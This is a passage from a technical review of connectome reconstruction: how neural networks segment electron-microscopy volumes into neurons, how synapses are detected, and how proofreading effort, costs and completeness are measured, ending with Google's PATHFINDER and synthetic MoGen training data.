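An affinity describes a pair of voxels, which helps where the image is coarse. A program that labelled each voxel as either cell or boundary would need at least one boundary voxel between any two neurons. With sections 40 nanometres thick, two neurons can occupy adjoining voxels with no room for a boundary voxel between them, but the affinity between those two voxels can still be low. *Large Scale Image Segmentation with Structured Loss based Deep Learning* (2017) gives low resolution as the reason for using affinities.

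The network is usually a U-Net, which shrinks the image in several stages to take in a wider area and then enlarges it again, adding back the fine detail from the earlier stages. Other software turns the affinities into neurons:

1. It marks voxels with high affinities as cell interior and finds the points deepest inside.
2. From each of these points it grows a region until the regions meet, a procedure called a watershed. The result is a large number of small pieces, or supervoxels, and ideally none of them crosses a membrane.
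3. It lists every pair of supervoxels that touch, with a score for the affinities across the contact.
4. It joins pairs in order of decreasing score, and stops at a threshold that the team has tuned on hand-traced neurites. This is agglomeration.

Suppose two supervoxels touch along 100 pairs of voxels, with a real membrane between them. Ninety-nine pairs have an affinity of 0.05, and one pair, at a faint spot in the membrane, has 0.95. The average is about 0.06, so a program that uses the average keeps the supervoxels apart. A program that used the highest value would merge two neurons because of that one pair.

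Lee, Zung and colleagues (2017), in *Superhuman Accuracy on the SNEMI3D Connectomics Challenge*, used the average. They also trained their network to predict affinities between more distant voxels as an extra task, and added artificial image defects to the training data. Their program was the first to beat the estimate of human accuracy on SNEMI3D, a small public benchmark. They cautioned against extrapolating from it to large reconstructions, and large datasets processed with programs of this kind have indeed still needed enormous amounts of manual correction.

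The threshold gives affinity methods a practical advantage. If a segmentation has too many merges, a laboratory can adjust the threshold to join fewer fragments without running the network again.

### Local shape descriptors

Most membranes are clear, so an affinity network can get nearly every voxel right by detecting thin dark lines. It fails at the rare places where the membrane is faint. Those places hardly affect the training loss, but a large volume contains many of them, and each can cause a split or a merge.

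Sheridan and colleagues dealt with this by training the network to predict local shape descriptors alongside the affinities, which is a harder task. For each voxel v, let S be the part of its neuron within a fixed distance of v. The descriptors are ten numbers about S: its size, the offset from v to its centre of mass (three numbers), and the covariance of its coordinates (six numbers), which captures how elongated S is and in which direction. To predict them, the network has to use its whole field of view, and the features it learns also help it infer a membrane where the image barely shows one.

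In one design, a single network predicts the descriptors and affinities together. In the most accurate design on the songbird data, one network predicts the descriptors, and a second predicts affinities from the descriptors and the raw image. Running two networks in a row doesn't by itself explain the gain, because feeding affinities from the first network into the second hardly improved accuracy.

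The team compared methods by variation of information, which measures how much two segmentations disagree. It is zero for a perfect match and has separate parts for splits and merges. On the songbird volume, the two-network shape-descriptor method scored 2.239 and flood-filling 2.256, effectively a tie. But flood-filling's merge part was lower, at 1.118 against 1.436, so it had less merge error and more split error. Its expected run length was also higher, at 16.7 micrometres against 13.5.

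Which of these is better depends on how much longer a merge takes to fix than a split. The difference was large with older correction tools, but Sheridan and colleagues point out that it may no longer be with newer ones. The choice may therefore depend on the correction stage that follows rather than on the segmentation itself.

### Steering along the neurite

RoboEM, from the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt, follows the centre line of a neurite instead of labelling voxels. Schmidt and colleagues took the idea from networks that steer cars along roads. The network receives an image box of about 1 × 1 × 0.7 micrometres, aligned with the neurite and extending further ahead of the current position than behind it. It outputs two curvatures, one for steering left or right and one for up or down. The program moves a short distance along the resulting curve, cuts out a new box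 and repeats.

A network trained only on perfect centre lines would not learn to correct its own small errors, which would add up. The team therefore also trained it from off-centre positions and wrong angles, with steering targets that led back to the middle before the path hit a membrane. The first version trained on just 14 axons totalling 1.2 millimetres in length.

RoboEM supplements an ordinary segmentation. It starts where an axon fragment ends and follows the axon into the next fragment. It then traces the same stretch backwards and accepts the join only if the two paths match. On 90 loose axon ends from mouse cortex, it completed 76 percent without error, against 74 percent for human annotators. People did better at places where axons cross and the segmentation may have merged them, with 94 percent correct against RoboEM's 78 percent.

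In a different block of mouse cortex, RoboEM reduced splits from 42.7 to 6.0 per millimetre of axon, while merges rose from 3.3 to 4.5. On human cortex that Google had segmented with flood-filling, splits fell from 65 to 28 per millimetre and merges rose from 1.7 to 3.1. Each test used five axons, with less than 2 millimetres of path in total, so the rates are rough. At RoboEM's mouse rates, the reconstruction of an axon 95 millimetres long would still contain about 570 splits and 430 merges.

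The earlier segmentation, not RoboEM, caused 86 to 92 percent of the remaining merges. At least 83 percent of the serious merges were close to misalignments, image defects or missing sections.

### What each method costs to run

Januszewski and colleagues measured the computing needed for their test volume of 520 × 520 × 256 voxels. Flood-filling took 4.6 × 10^15 operations, or about 66 million per voxel, and the affinity network of the time took 0.14 × 10^15, or about 2 million per voxel. A cubic millimetre imaged at 10 nanometres contains roughly 10^15 voxels. A graphics processor that sustained 10^14 operations per second would need about 21 years to flood-fill that volume and about eight months to compute its affinities.

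Much of the difference comes from tracing each neuron separately. An axon 100 nanometres thick takes up about 7 percent of the field of view, but the network computes a value for every voxel in it. When the network later traces the neighbouring axon, it processes most of the same voxels again. The field of view also moves in small steps, so successive positions overlap by 42 to 75 percent. Inside a thick dendrite, where it can visit every position on a grid with a spacing of 8 × 8 × 4 voxels, the network may process the same voxel about 70 times. An affinity network needs to process each voxel roughly once, however many neurons there are.

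Affinities are also easier to compute on many machines at once. The value at a voxel depends only on the image within a fixed distance, so a team can cut the volume into overlapping blocks and process them in any order. A team can also split flood-filling into blocks, but each step along a neurite needs the mask from the previous step, so extra machines can't speed up the tracing of one neuron within a block. Tracing an axon 95 millimetres long would take more than a million steps of 80 nanometres.

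With either method, the software has to match neurons across block edges, where the outlines from two separate runs never agree exactly. Meirovitch, Matveev and colleagues (2016), in *A Multi-Pass Approach to Large-Scale Connectomics*, cut a thin slab across each border and ran agglomeration again inside it. With a very small network for finding membranes, they processed 120,000 cubic micrometres of mouse cortex in hours on a single many-core computer. They proposed using the time saved for a slower second pass over places that looked wrong, which is similar to how RoboEM was later used.

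| Method | Computing cost | Parallel running | Accuracy in a published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood-filling network | About 66 million operations per voxel in 2016 | By block, but one step at a time within each neuron | Error-free path of 1.1 mm in songbird, mostly on neurites with cell bodies |
| Affinity network | About 2 million operations per voxel in 2016 | By block, all neurons together | Better than the human estimate on SNEMI3D |
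| Affinities with local shape descriptors | About a hundredth of flood-filling in 2022 | By block, all neurons together | Level with flood-filling in songbird by variation of information, with more merges |
| RoboEM, after segmentation | Less than 20 percent on top of shape descriptors | By fragment end | Splits cut from 42.7 to 6.0 per mm in mouse cortex |

*Learning and Segmenting Dense Voxel Embeddings for 3D Neuron Reconstruction* (2019) compared segmentation at 6 × 6 × 29 and 12 × 12 × 29 nanometres and found no significant loss of accuracy at the coarser resolution, which needs a quarter as many voxels. That test used a small benchmark volume, but larger projects have also segmented at reduced resolution. The project that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex imaged the tissue at 4 nanometres but segmented it at 8.

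For an entire mouse brain, Sheridan and colleagues estimated in 2022 that flood-filling would occupy 1,000 graphics processors for 226 years.

### What large projects use in 2025 and 2026

*FGNet* (2025) calls affinity prediction followed by watershed the dominant approach. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes a large project that added steps to this approach. One network predicted affinities, and another labelled each voxel as cell body, axon, dendrite, glia (the brain's supporting cells) or blood vessel. The agglomeration software used these labels to avoid joining neurons to glia or axons to dendrites. The team also blanked out places where the sections were badly aligned, so the software left gaps there.

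The automatic segmentation traced dendrites well. When the team compared them with corrected versions, 99 percent of the inputs assigned to a cell body were right. Excitatory axons, which are thinner, remained in pieces beyond their first stretch. Despite all the safeguards, the segmentation also contained 7,050 objects that each wrongly joined two or more neurons. One object beside a large blood vessel contained 172 neuronal nuclei.

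Google has continued to use flood-filling networks. Jain (2024), in *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*, describes their use on samples from a large part of the fly brain to a cubic millimetre of human cortex. The method also works on images from light microscopes. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* reports training flood-filling networks on images of hippocampal tissue that had been swelled in a gel, with an effective voxel size of about 10 nanometres. Google's PATHFINDER corrects the output of flood-filling networks. Much of the competition has therefore moved from producing the first segmentation to correcting its errors.

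Researchers keep proposing new networks for the first step. *FGNet* adapts SAM2, a general-purpose image segmentation model, to neurons. *NeuroMamba* (2026) combines one module for sharp boundaries with another that tracks continuity over longer distances. Good scores on public benchmarks may not carry over to large volumes. Sheridan and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed with the size of the test region. The three test volumes of CREMI, a widely used benchmark, together contain less tissue than the smallest songbird region they tested.

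### Finding synapses and their direction

A segmentation shows which neurons touch, but most contacts between neurons are not synapses, so separate networks find the synapses. In the visual cortex project, one network marked the voxels in synaptic clefts, the gaps between the two cells at each synapse. The software grouped neighbouring marked voxels into clefts and discarded groups smaller than 40 voxels. A second network then received the image around each cleft, with the cleft highlighted, and marked the sending and receiving sides. The software looked up which segmented cell was on each side and recorded a connection from the sending cell to the receiving cell.

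The team found 524 million clefts this way and checked the software against 8,611 synapses that people had marked in 70 small samples. Of the software's detections, 96 percent were real (precision), and it found 89 percent of the real synapses (recall). On a separate set of 191 synapses, it assigned the two partners correctly 98 percent of the time. If the samples are representative, about 21 million of the detections are false, and the software missed about 62 million of the block's roughly 565 million synapses.

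The effect of missed synapses on the wiring diagram depends on how many synapses a typical connection has. If the misses are independent, the software misses 11 percent of connections with one synapse and about 0.1 percent of those with three. Most cortical connections have only one. In the human sample that Jain describes, this was true of 96.5 percent of the contacts between an axon and a target cell.

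Fly synapses need a different approach, because one sending site often faces several receiving cells. The program Synful uses a single U-Net to mark the voxels on the receiving side and predict, for each one, an arrow pointing to the sending site. It then groups the marked voxels, drops groups with low scores, picks a point in each remaining group and follows the arrow from that point to the sending site. People can train Synful by marking pairs of points, without outlining any cells. It needs a finished segmentation only for the last step, when software assigns the two points to neurons.

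In both systems, a correctly detected synapse is of little use if it lies on an unattached fragment. One corrected neuron in the visual cortex dataset had 1,412 output synapses, and about a quarter of them were on loose pieces. These included many spine heads that had been separated from their dendrites in tracing, because spine necks are thin and easy to lose. In a small test, RoboEM raised the share of spine heads attached to a dendrite from 70 to 94 percent, and 97 percent of the attachments were correct. At present, a cortical wiring diagram probably loses more connections to tracing errors than to errors in synapse detection.

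### What a laboratory can run itself

Google released the code for flood-filling networks in 2018, along with a viewer for the results, and later released TensorStore, a library for handling very large image files. But the method is hard to run well. Sheridan and colleagues couldn't include their own flood-filling run in their comparison because it required too much computing power and expertise.

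The code for local shape descriptors is also open, and other groups use it. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* describes a project that segmented insect brains with the public package and the single-network design.

The most complete open package so far is probably *Catena* (Mohinta, Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2026), which is built from existing methods. It combines local shape descriptors and Synful with a program that predicts which transmitter a synapse uses, and it links to correction tools. Each part comes in a container, which bundles the program with all the other software it needs, so an update elsewhere doesn't break it. Catena divides a large volume into chunks and records which ones have finished, so an interrupted job can resume where it stopped. The package also supplies trained models that a laboratory can adapt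 to its own images. Mohinta and colleagues list the measures users should compute but give no accuracy scores of their own, so a new user can't tell in advance how well the supplied models will do.

Companies offer segmentation as a service. scalable minds' *End-to-end solution for connectomic reconstruction* describes work on mouse, macaque and human tissue, and reports that the company had to retrain its models for the two primates. Foresight Institute's *AI for whole brain circuit mapping* introduces Zetta AI, whose chief executive, Thomas Macrina, previously managed the computing team that segmented the female fly brain and the mouse visual cortex.

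A laboratory with a few graphics processors and a block of up to about a million cubic micrometres can reasonably start with shape descriptors. It will need labelled examples from its own tissue. For the songbird data, about 200 cubic micrometres of labelled tissue, spread over 33 small volumes, were enough. The laboratory should also mask out cell bodies, blood vessels and myelin before segmenting, because every method Sheridan and colleagues tried did much worse on large regions without a mask. The test neurites should include thin axons picked at random from the block, since those will need most of the correction.

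## Correcting the tracing by hand

Mouse axons are so long that even a program making less than one mistake per millimetre of neurite would trace almost none of them correctly from end to end. Berg and colleagues call proofreading the most labour-intensive part of making a connectome.

### How errors add up along an axon

If errors fall at random along a neurite, at an average rate of r per millimetre, the chance that a stretch of L millimetres contains none is exp(−rL). At 0.76 errors per millimetre, one millimetre has no errors about 47 percent of the time, and five millimetres about 2 percent. A 40-millimetre axon has about 30 errors on average, and its chance of having none is less than one in a trillion. To have an even chance of tracing that axon without a mistake, the program could average no more than one error every 58 millimetres.

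The wiring diagram depends mainly on whether each synapse is still attached to its cell body. If all the errors are splits, a synapse two millimetres along the axon has a 22 percent chance of staying attached. Branching keeps more synapses attached because it puts most of them much closer to the cell body than the axon's total length would suggest. On an unbranched 40-millimetre axon, only about 3 percent of evenly spaced synapses would stay attached.

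Real errors cluster at thin stretches of axon and in damaged sections. For the same average rate, clustering leaves more axons with no errors and the rest with more errors each. But 0.76 errors per millimetre is a low rate for thin mouse axons, since RoboEM left about ten per millimetre in its test on mouse cortex.

This problem is hard to see in tests on small blocks. *Large-Scale Automatic Reconstruction of Neuronal Processes from Electron Microscopy Images* (2013) describes 93 objects that software traced through 27,000 cubic micrometres of brain without proofreading. A cube of that volume is only 30 micrometres on a side, so software that made 0.76 errors per millimetre would still have a 98 percent chance of tracing an axon straight across it without a mistake.

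### Why some errors matter more than others

Many tracing errors do little damage. *Quantitative neuroanatomy for connectomics in Drosophila* found that most errors in flies were on twigs, the thin side branches that lack microtubules (the stiff rods inside thicker branches). Most pairs of neurons that share several synapses connect through more than one twig, so missing one twig usually weakens a connection in the tracing without removing it.

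A merge near a cell body gives one neuron all the inputs and outputs of another. If A merges with B and B merges with C, all three become one object. If merges joined neurons at random and there were as many merges as neurons, about 80 percent of the neurons would end up in a single object. Real merges join neighbours, so the share would differ, but a modest number of merges can still make a large part of a map unusable. In the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex mapped by the MICrONS project, the 7,050 wrongly merged objects contained 17,753 neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that nobody could analyse those cells until the team separated them. Merges also take longer to repair than splits, because the proofreader has to work out which pieces belong on each side of the false contact.

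Mouse axons are harder to correct than fly neurons, mainly because they are longer. Neurons in the female fly brain average about 1.1 millimetres of neurite, so at 0.76 errors per millimetre they average less than one error each. At the same rate, a 95-millimetre cortical axon would have about 72. Thickness also matters. In flies, most output synapses are on the thicker branches, which software and people both trace well. The excitatory axons of mouse cortex are thin for most of their length, and a split error loses everything beyond it. Inhibitory axons there are slightly thicker, and software traces them more completely.

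People proofreading a fly connectome can also find missing branches by comparing neurons, because many fly neurons have a near-identical partner on the other side of the brain. This doesn't work in mouse cortex, where neurons have no such partner.

### What a proofreader does

A proofreader usually works with two linked views. One shows the microscope image with each segment in its own colour, and the other shows the selected segments as solid shapes that the proofreader can rotate. Neuroglancer, a free browser-based viewer from Google, provides both.

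Proofreaders first need to find a neuron to correct. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* started from cell nuclei that software had detected. Most of a fly's sensory neurons have their cell bodies outside its central nervous system, so for these the team chose 47 planes, mostly one per nerve, and started from every neurite that crossed them.

The next step is to remove pieces that belong to other cells, which *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* calls cleaning. Odd shapes often reveal a merge. An object with two cell bodies is certainly wrong. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* lists subtler signs, such as a dendrite that suddenly changes width or an axon branch that doubles back sharply towards the cell body. At the suspicious place, the proofreader finds the false contact in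 the image and marks points on either side of it, and the software makes the cut.

The proofreader then extends the neuron by going to each loose end and scrolling through the sections to see whether the neurite continues. If it does, the proofreader adds the next fragment and repeats this at the new end. A loose end may also be where the neurite actually stops. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) report in *Autoproof* that annotators often found a synapse where a fly neuron really ended, and that ends without a synapse were often false splits.

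*Guided Proofreading of Automatic Segmentations for Connectomics* (2017) reports that looking for errors took up most of the proofreading time, even with semi-automatic correction tools. *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* therefore used software to highlight every branch point and tip, which also provided a record of where people had already looked. With this help, proofreading the dendrites of one cell took about ten minutes.

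Part of that speed came from leaving some errors uncorrected. The team did not systematically reattach loose spine heads, which earlier estimates put at 10 to 15 percent of the total. It also left many stray axon pieces on dendrites, because software could filter them out during analysis. On inhibitory axons with thousands of synapses, the proofreaders followed the thick branches first and didn't trace every branch to its tip.

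A second pass catches mistakes caused by lapses in attention. *Quantitative neuroanatomy for connectomics in Drosophila* describes a procedure in which the reviewer follows every branch from its tip back towards the cell body. Along the way, the neurite should gradually get thicker and gain microtubules. Because the route is fixed, the reviewer doesn't have to decide where to go next and can concentrate on finding missed synapses and places where the microtubules break off.

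### Tools for many people editing one map

Hundreds of people may edit the same segmentation, so the software has to keep their edits consistent and store earlier versions. MICrONS uses a system called the ChunkedGraph, which stores each neuron as a network of supervoxels, the small pieces produced by the first stage of segmentation. A merge adds a link between two supervoxels, and a split removes links. The images and supervoxels stay the same, so even an edit to a very large neuron changes only a small part of the stored data.

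CAVE, the Connectome Annotation Versioning Engine, combines this editable segmentation with tables of synapses, cell types and proofreading status. It ties each synapse to a position in the tissue, so when someone reassigns a branch to a different neuron, CAVE reassigns the synapses on that branch too. Researchers can also repeat an old analysis on the map as it stood on a given date.

| Tool | What it does | Example of use |
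|---|---|---|
| Neuroglancer | Shows images and segments together in a browser | MICrONS; male fly |
| ChunkedGraph and CAVE | Store edits, versions and annotations | MICrONS; mouse hippocampus |
| FlyWire | Lets an online community edit a shared fly brain | Female fly brain |
| NeuVue | Gives proofreaders suggested errors to check | MICrONS |
| CATMAID | Lets people trace neurons as lines of points and records who reviewed each point | Fly circuits traced by hand |
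| NeuTu, Neu3 and DVID | Janelia's editing programs and its versioned database | Male fly |

### Whole neurons or yes-or-no questions

In focused proofreading, software selects pairs of touching fragments, and a proofreader inspects each location in turn and decides whether the two fragments belong together. Huang and colleagues explain that these pairs usually received an intermediate score from the segmentation, a little too low to join them automatically.

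The software can also present the most useful questions first. *Focused Proofreading* (2014) tested two sets of questions, one chosen for its effect on the volume of the traced neurons and the other for its effect on synapses. Presenting the volume questions before the synapse questions reduced the number of questions by only about 2 percent. *Guided Proofreading of Automatic Segmentations for Connectomics* extended the idea to merge errors. Its software drew possible boundaries through a suspicious object, so the user could accept or reject a cut instead of drawing one.

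Proofreaders can answer yes-or-no questions quickly and divide them up easily, but the questions cover only errors that the software has already flagged. Each question also shows only a small part of the neuron, so a join that looks convincing close up may still produce an impossible shape. In the male fly data, proofreaders accepted only about one in five proposed joins, so they spent much of their time rejecting them. Reviewing a whole neuron takes longer, but it can reveal errors that no program has flagged.

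Berg and colleagues used both approaches on the male fly. The proofreaders first attached loose cell bodies to their main branches and separated the major merges, a step the team calls cleaving. They then traced the large branches until no obvious splits remained. After that, they answered yes-or-no questions about medium and small fragments.

The next step was orphan linking, in which a proofreader follows a loose fragment to a known neuron without being told which one. A person can do about 200 of these a day. The project tried to attach every fragment with at least 100 synaptic connections, or at least 50 in the central brain and right optic lobe. Finally, proofreaders inspected whole neurons in the same two regions, often side by side with others of the same type. Elsewhere, the team relied on specialists to notice errors while sorting neurons into types.

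### How long it has taken

Zanichelli and colleagues report that a 2018 project needed an average of 11.2 hours for each of 120 neurons in the female fly brain, before automatic segmentation was available for that brain. The hemibrain, a 2020 map of about half of a female fly's central brain, started from an automatic segmentation and still took an estimated 50 to 100 person-years for more than 22,000 neurons. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about five to nine hours per neuron.

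Correcting the tracing of FlyWire's female fly brain took 33 person-years for 139,255 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues give this as 19 minutes per neuron, but at 2,000 hours per person-year it comes to about 28 minutes. By June 2023, about 250 people had made 2.7 million edits to that brain, or about 19 edits per neuron.

Proofreading the male fly took a little longer per neuron. Berg and colleagues estimate 44 person-years for 166,691 neurons, or about 32 minutes each. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, which announced the version published in *Cell* in September 2026, repeats the 44-year total. The estimate comes from edit logs and task records, and covers 29 proofreaders working over three years. A separate group of specialists later examined every neuron while sorting them into types, so the total amount of human checking was probably higher.

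In the mouse, MICrONS had recorded 1,046,656 edits by September 2024, of which automated correction software made more than 164,000. Proofreaders had removed the merges from the axons of 1,433 neurons and extended those axons to varying degrees. These neurons were 1.7 percent of the 84,035 that the team had separated into individual objects. The whole block contains only about 120,000 neurons, so the figure of about 200,000 proofread neurons in *ConnectomeBench* (2025) is too high.

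Each of those mouse axons needed between 100 and 1,000 edits. A full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon extensions a week, or about 10 to 15 an hour. At that pace, correcting one axon takes about 7 to 100 hours. If the axons with close to 1,000 edits were also the longest, at 19 to 32 millimetres, they needed 30 to 50 edits per millimetre, at least 40 times the rate of 0.76 per millimetre.

Thomas Macrina of Zetta AI, which sells reconstruction services, estimated for Zanichelli and colleagues that correcting the local axon of one mouse pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory type in the cortex, takes about 40 hours. This fits well with the MICrONS edit counts. Outsourced work at $10 an hour would cost $400 per axon, while a laboratory that hires a reconstruction service may pay $500 to $1,000.

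| Dataset | Neurons corrected | Time per neuron | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female fly, by hand, 2018 | 120 | 11.2 hours | Tracing from the images |
| Hemibrain, 2020 | More than 22,000 | 5–9 hours | Correction of an automatic segmentation |
| Female fly brain, 2024 | 139,255 | 19–28 minutes | Whole neurons, with many small twigs missing |
| Male fly central nervous system, 2026 | 166,691 | About 32 minutes | Whole neurons, with many small twigs missing |
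| Mouse visual cortex, dendrites | 1,188 excitatory cells with only dendrites corrected | About 10 minutes | Branch points and tips |
| Mouse visual cortex, axons | 1,433 by September 2024 | About 40 hours for a pyramidal neuron | The part of the axon inside the block |
| Human temporal cortex | 104 of about 16,000 | Perhaps 3.5 hours or more | Uncertain |

People cite a figure of just over 3.5 hours per neuron for the human sample, but a published measurement behind it is hard to find. If it is roughly right, it is probably so far below the 40 hours for a mouse neuron because people followed less axon. The human sample is a slab less than a fifth of a millimetre thick, so many axons leave it after a short distance. At the MICrONS pace, 3.5 hours is enough for 35 to 50 edits, fewer than even the easiest mouse axons needed. The 40 hours is an estimate for one of the hardest cell types in a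 much thicker block, so the two figures don't show that human neurons are eleven times easier to correct.

Even the mouse figure covers only a local axon. The longest excitatory axon in the MICrONS block measured 18.9 millimetres, a fifth of the average length of cortical axons traced through the whole brain.

Measurements of working time also depend on how a team defines it. Zheng and colleagues added up the gaps between successive edits to each neuron in their mouse hippocampus data, treating gaps longer than an hour as breaks. This method counts a 50-minute break as work and leaves out any time spent looking at the neuron before the first edit or after the last one. They divided the length of the corrected axon by the total time, ignoring branches shorter than 100 micrometres. A rate in millimetres per hour is easier to compare between projects than hours per neuron, because it accounts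 for differences in length. Macrina reported a fivefold improvement in proofreading efficiency for pyramidal axons in a hippocampus dataset, which would reduce the $400 to about $80 if it carried over to cortex.

Measuring effort per neuron can also leave out much of the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an earlier project in mouse cortex that took 4,000 hours to correct a block of 90 × 90 × 60 micrometres, less than a two-thousandth of a cubic millimetre. The people on that project mostly fixed splits and merges in axons and attached spines to dendrites. Nearly all the axons in a block that small come from cells outside it, so a count of finished neurons would omit most of the work.

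### Deciding when to stop

No large project corrects every fragment. The finished male fly map still contains 84.6 million orphan fragments, most of which have very few synapses. At 200 a day, one person would need about 1,700 years to examine them all.

Berg and colleagues had several reasons to think they had found essentially all the neurons. They had examined every fragment of the original segmentation with more than 100 synaptic connections. Of the 141,780 nuclei that software had linked to neurons, 98.9 percent belonged to a proofread cell. The number of neurons matched earlier maps of the fly brain and nerve cord. People still could not find where some large fragments belonged, because the images were damaged or the shapes were complicated. These orphans included 5,329 with 100 or more connections.

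Synapses are measured separately by connection completeness, the share of synapses with both sides on identified neurons. It is only 40.1 percent in the male fly, mainly because of the receiving side. In the regions where neurons connect, 94 percent of the sending sites are on proofread neurons, but only 42 percent of the receiving sites are. If the two sides are independent, the expected completeness is about 39 percent (0.94 × 0.42), so attaching more sending sites to proofread neurons would hardly raise it.

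The average also hides differences between neurons. Even a perfectly traced neuron can have an incomplete list of targets if the neurons it connects to are not fully traced. Berg and colleagues therefore calculate downstream capture, the share of a neuron's output connections that reach traced cells. It varies widely in the central brain, partly because proofreaders corrected more of the receiving side in some regions than in others.

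Each further gain in completeness takes more labour, because the remaining fragments have fewer synapses. Software attached about 200,000 of the male fly's small orphans, which would have taken one person about four years, but connection completeness rose by only 1.3 percentage points. At the same rate, raising completeness from 40 to 60 percent by hand would take more than 60 person-years, which is more than the original proofreading took.

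Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how the map will be used. Carey Priebe, Joshua Vogelstein and Davi Bock argued in 2013 that, for a fixed budget, a large map with many errors can be better for testing hypotheses about a network than a small map with few. Their model treated errors as random noise that did not bias the results, but real errors do bias them. A single split near the cell body can remove all of a neuron's outputs, which makes connections look rarer than they are.

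One way to measure this bias is to replay the proofreading. Researchers took every edit from a thoroughly proofread column of mouse visual cortex and worked out which edits each synapse depended on. They could then rebuild the network with some edits left out and recalculate statistics such as the chance that one cell type connects to another. They applied the edits in random order, in the order people had made them, or from the cell body outwards.

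The order of edits matters because some synapses depend on a whole chain of them. A synapse far out on an axon might need five joins to link it to the cell body. If a team makes 80 percent of the necessary joins at random, all five will be in place only 33 percent of the time. If the team works outwards from the cell body, the same number of joins will attach every synapse on the inner part of the axon and none beyond it. The two resulting maps could give quite different connection statistics. A statistic that settles after the first few edits needs little proofreading, while one that is still changing at the end probably needs more.

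Incomplete proofreading can also be mistaken for a biological difference. Philipp Schlegel and colleagues compared connections between cell types in the two halves of the female fly brain and in the hemibrain. They simulated how much connection strengths would vary just because each map was missing some synapses, and on average 65 percent of the observed differences fell within that range. A researcher looking for signs of learning or individuality in such maps would first have to rule out uneven proofreading.

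An emulation requires the connections of individual neurons, not just averages across cell types. In the MICrONS data, correcting a neuron's axon gives a fairly good list of its outputs, because the automatic tracing handles dendrites well. Depending on the cell, 60 to 95 percent of its output synapses lead to a neuron with a known cell body. With a few hundred corrected axons, researchers can therefore answer many questions about which cell types connect. But most of the synapses a neuron receives come from axons that nobody has traced back to their cell bodies, and correcting the neuron itself does not identify them. To list all of one neuron's inputs, proofreaders would have to correct the axon of every neuron that sends signals to it, including those with cell bodies outside the block.

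## Automating the correction of tracing errors

Proofreaders catch many errors because they look at much more of a neuron than the segmentation network processed. Some newer programs also process this wider view, while others automate the yes-or-no decisions that people make in focused proofreading.

### How PATHFINDER joins fragments

Januszewski, Templier and colleagues, in *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, described Google's system in May 2025. It works in four stages:

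1. A flood-filling network produces an over-segmented volume, in which single neurons are in several pieces.
2. The program finds possible ways to join the pieces.
3. A classifier called SHAPE scores how plausible each resulting object would be as part of a neuron.
4. The program searches through combinations of joins for the best overall reconstruction.

SHAPE works from geometry alone, without the microscope image. According to *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026), software prepares SHAPE's input by wrapping an object in a surface mesh, picking a point on the object's centre line and sampling 8,192 points from the mesh within 10 micrometres of that point. Each sample also includes the direction and curvature of the surface there. A cube of tissue 20 micrometres across contains eight billion voxels at 10 nanometres, and a neurite fills very little of it, so the samples describe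 the neurite with far less data.

The team trained SHAPE on pieces of 1,795 proofread axons as positive examples and on artificially joined pieces of two different neurites as negative examples. The team also rotated the examples at random and moved each point by about 16 nanometres, so that the classifier could not rely on orientation or the exact position of the surface.

PATHFINDER has to consider possible joins together. Suppose fragment A ends near the start of both B and C. Joining A to B gives a plausible axon, and so does joining A to C, but joining all three gives a fork with two branches running in parallel. A program that considered each pair separately might accept both joins. Twenty possible joins allow about a million combinations (2^20), so PATHFINDER can't try every combination in a large volume. It uses SHAPE's scores to guide the search.

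A team can adjust the score below which SHAPE classifies an object as implausible. Raising this threshold leaves more splits, and lowering it lets through more merges.

### What the factor of 84 measures

Januszewski and colleagues tested PATHFINDER on a block of mouse cortex imaged by ion milling with a multi-beam microscope. People had proofread every neurite in the block, so PATHFINDER's axons could be compared with corrected ones throughout. PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as the previous best method. In a later run, Rieger and colleagues measured 0.7947 errors per millimetre of axon. RoboEM had left about 10.5 per millimetre in a different block of mouse cortex, though that test covered only five axons.

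PATHFINDER's better-known result is an increase in proofreading throughput of "up to 84×". This figure compares it with earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain, not with people correcting the same tissue after older software had traced it. Rieger and colleagues apply the factor to the lower estimate in the Wellcome Trust's 2023 report, which reduces 300,000 person-years of proofreading to about 3,600.

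A tenfold reduction in errors would account for only part of an 84-fold speedup in proofreading, leaving a factor of about eight to explain. The Wellcome estimate may have assumed worse segmentation than the method PATHFINDER was tested against, or slower correction tools. Alternatively, PATHFINDER may have removed more of the errors that take longest to fix.

Correcting the errors in the remaining 3,600 person-years would also require very fast work. If the whole mouse brain had as much axon per cubic millimetre as the cortex, it would contain about 2,000 kilometres. At 0.79 errors per millimetre, that is 1.6 billion errors, and at 2,000 hours per person-year, proofreaders would have about 16 seconds for each. In the mouse visual cortex, a full-time proofreader took four to six minutes per axon extension. Sixteen seconds is plausible for answering a yes-or-no question about a place that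 software has already flagged, but not for searching an axon for mistakes. The figure of 84 could also hold if proofreaders left most of the small errors uncorrected, as they did in the fly maps. It is best read as a projection based on favourable assumptions.

### Synthetic neurites for training

More proofread examples make SHAPE more accurate, but people have to produce them. Rieger and colleagues tried adding artificial examples made with MoGen, a program that generates neurite shapes as point clouds.

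MoGen uses a method called flow matching. During training, the program takes a real shape x₁ and a cloud of random points x₀, and mixes them to give an intermediate cloud

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁,

where t runs from 0 to 1. The network sees the intermediate cloud and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction in which each point has to move. To generate a new neurite, the program starts from random points and follows the predicted directions in 100 small steps. An early design left stray points floating beside the neurite. The team mostly solved this by also giving the network the relative positions of each point's 16 nearest neighbours.

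For SHAPE, the team trained a version of MoGen only on false joins, generated 126 million synthetic ones, and replaced 10 percent of the real negative examples with these. With the synthetic examples, the error rate fell from 0.7947 to 0.7595 per millimetre, a 4.4 percent drop that the team equates to saving 157 person-years of proofreading for a whole mouse brain. Januszewski and Rieger (2026) report in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* that most of the improvement came from fewer merges.

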